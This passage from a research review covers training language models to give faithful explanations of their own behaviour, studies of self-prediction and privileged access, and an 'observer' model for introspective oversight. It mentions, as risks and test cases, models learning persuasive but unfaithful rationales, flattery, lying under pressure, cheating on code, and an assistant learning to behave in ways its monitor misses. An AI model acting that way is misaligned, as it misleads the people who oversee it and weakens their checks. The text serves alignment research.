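maximize L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

L(θ) is the ordinary objective for a model with parameters θ, λ is the weight on consistency, and E is the average over pairs of questions x and responses y. For a chain of thought, researchers would change a factor that the chain presents as decisive and check whether the chain explains the difference between the answers before and after the change. For example, if a chain cites the label of *Little Queen*, changing that label should change the answer.

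A model that writes the derivation but recalls Portrait Records would fail this check. Training could fix the mismatch by teaching the model either to report that it recalled the label or to use the articles. Pres and colleagues include both in their framework, as self-description and self-alignment respectively. A user may well prefer the model that uses the articles, but an engineer who wants to know how the existing model works needs the first fix, because the second replaces the process that the explanation was supposed to describe.

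A model can also be consistent without giving good answers. If it replied "I don't know" to every version of the question, it would never contradict itself. Pres and colleagues therefore want to combine the objective with ordinary training, or to limit how far the model drifts. They leave open how much capability the model would lose, but argue that consistent explanations could be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes uses. They also warn that if people judge the consistency, a model may learn to produce persuasive rationales, which is the problem such training was meant to solve.

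### Whether a model has special access to itself

A model might learn to predict its own behavior from many examples, as an outside observer would. To test whether it uses anything besides the examples, researchers train a second model on them and compare how well the two models predict the first one's behavior. If the first model did better, that would suggest it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that the examples don't contain.

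Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right response is "u". They trained each model on 30,000 examples and tested it on six datasets unseen in training, without letting it write any reasoning first.

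In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what happens when researchers replace one of a target model's hidden states, and how the target's answer changes when they remove a hint from the question. The target stayed fixed, so a model explaining "itself" is a trained copy explaining the original.

| What the models predicted | Same model | Other model |
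|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 3.1 70B's answers (Binder and colleagues) | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's answers (Binder and colleagues) | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether Llama 3.1 70B gives in to a user's influence (Binder and colleagues) | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Effect of replacing a hidden state in Qwen3-8B (Li and colleagues) | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
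| Effect of removing a hint from Qwen3-8B's question (Li and colleagues) | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

More data did not close the gap in the first row, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The advantage also held in the opposite direction, so it can't come simply from one model being stronger. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that differences in training data or learning tendencies may make each model better at predicting itself without any introspection.

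Another result from Li and colleagues fits this objection. They trained several models to describe which inputs activate particular features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The advantage apparently came from having similar internal representations, which a model shares with its close relatives.

The results on hints also conflict. Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction on questions about a user's influence, while Li and colleagues found a large one. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites other work in which training did not always produce this advantage. Privileged access is therefore not yet established for these questions, which are the kind that explanations most need to answer.

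Even a clear advantage would not show that a model can describe its reasoning. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may silently work out "Fuji" and then pick the second letter, which would be a form of latent two-hop reasoning. A model could do this perfectly and still have no information about why it would have written "Fuji". This mechanism would also explain why their models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review.

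### Explanations that follow changed behavior

A model that has only memorized facts about itself should keep repeating them after its behavior changes. Binder and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it anything about its new behavior. On questions where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

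In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a certain cue, using its original behavior as the reference. A second term in the training objective kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones. The behavior still drifted a little, so some of the reference explanations became false. For example, a model that originally answered A with a hint and B without it might now answer B both times.

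In such cases, the model's explanation matched its current behavior 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. It had never been trained on explanations of this new behavior. When Guo and colleagues removed the term that limited drift, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

They also replaced hidden states to see whether the answer and the explanation shared a computation. Replacements that moved the answer tended to move the explanation the same way, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the limit on drift. This is the best evidence so far that training can tie a report to the process behind the answer. But the report covers only whether a given cue made a difference, not how the model got from the question to the answer.

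*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tests a model's reports on a wider range of its behavior. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. They trained the observer on questions with checkable answers, such as how the assistant would respond to a prompt or which hidden instruction had shaped a response. They tested it on other behavior, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on code.

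The observer scored 0.907 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two larger models scored 0.684 and 0.647 after training on the same data, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. But a stronger outside model with no such training reached 0.828 from the transcripts alone, so the two larger models are a weak baseline. When the observer and an outside model both reasoned before answering, they scored almost the same, 0.823 and 0.822.

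The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has just learned to model the assistant well. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant could learn to behave in ways the observer misses.
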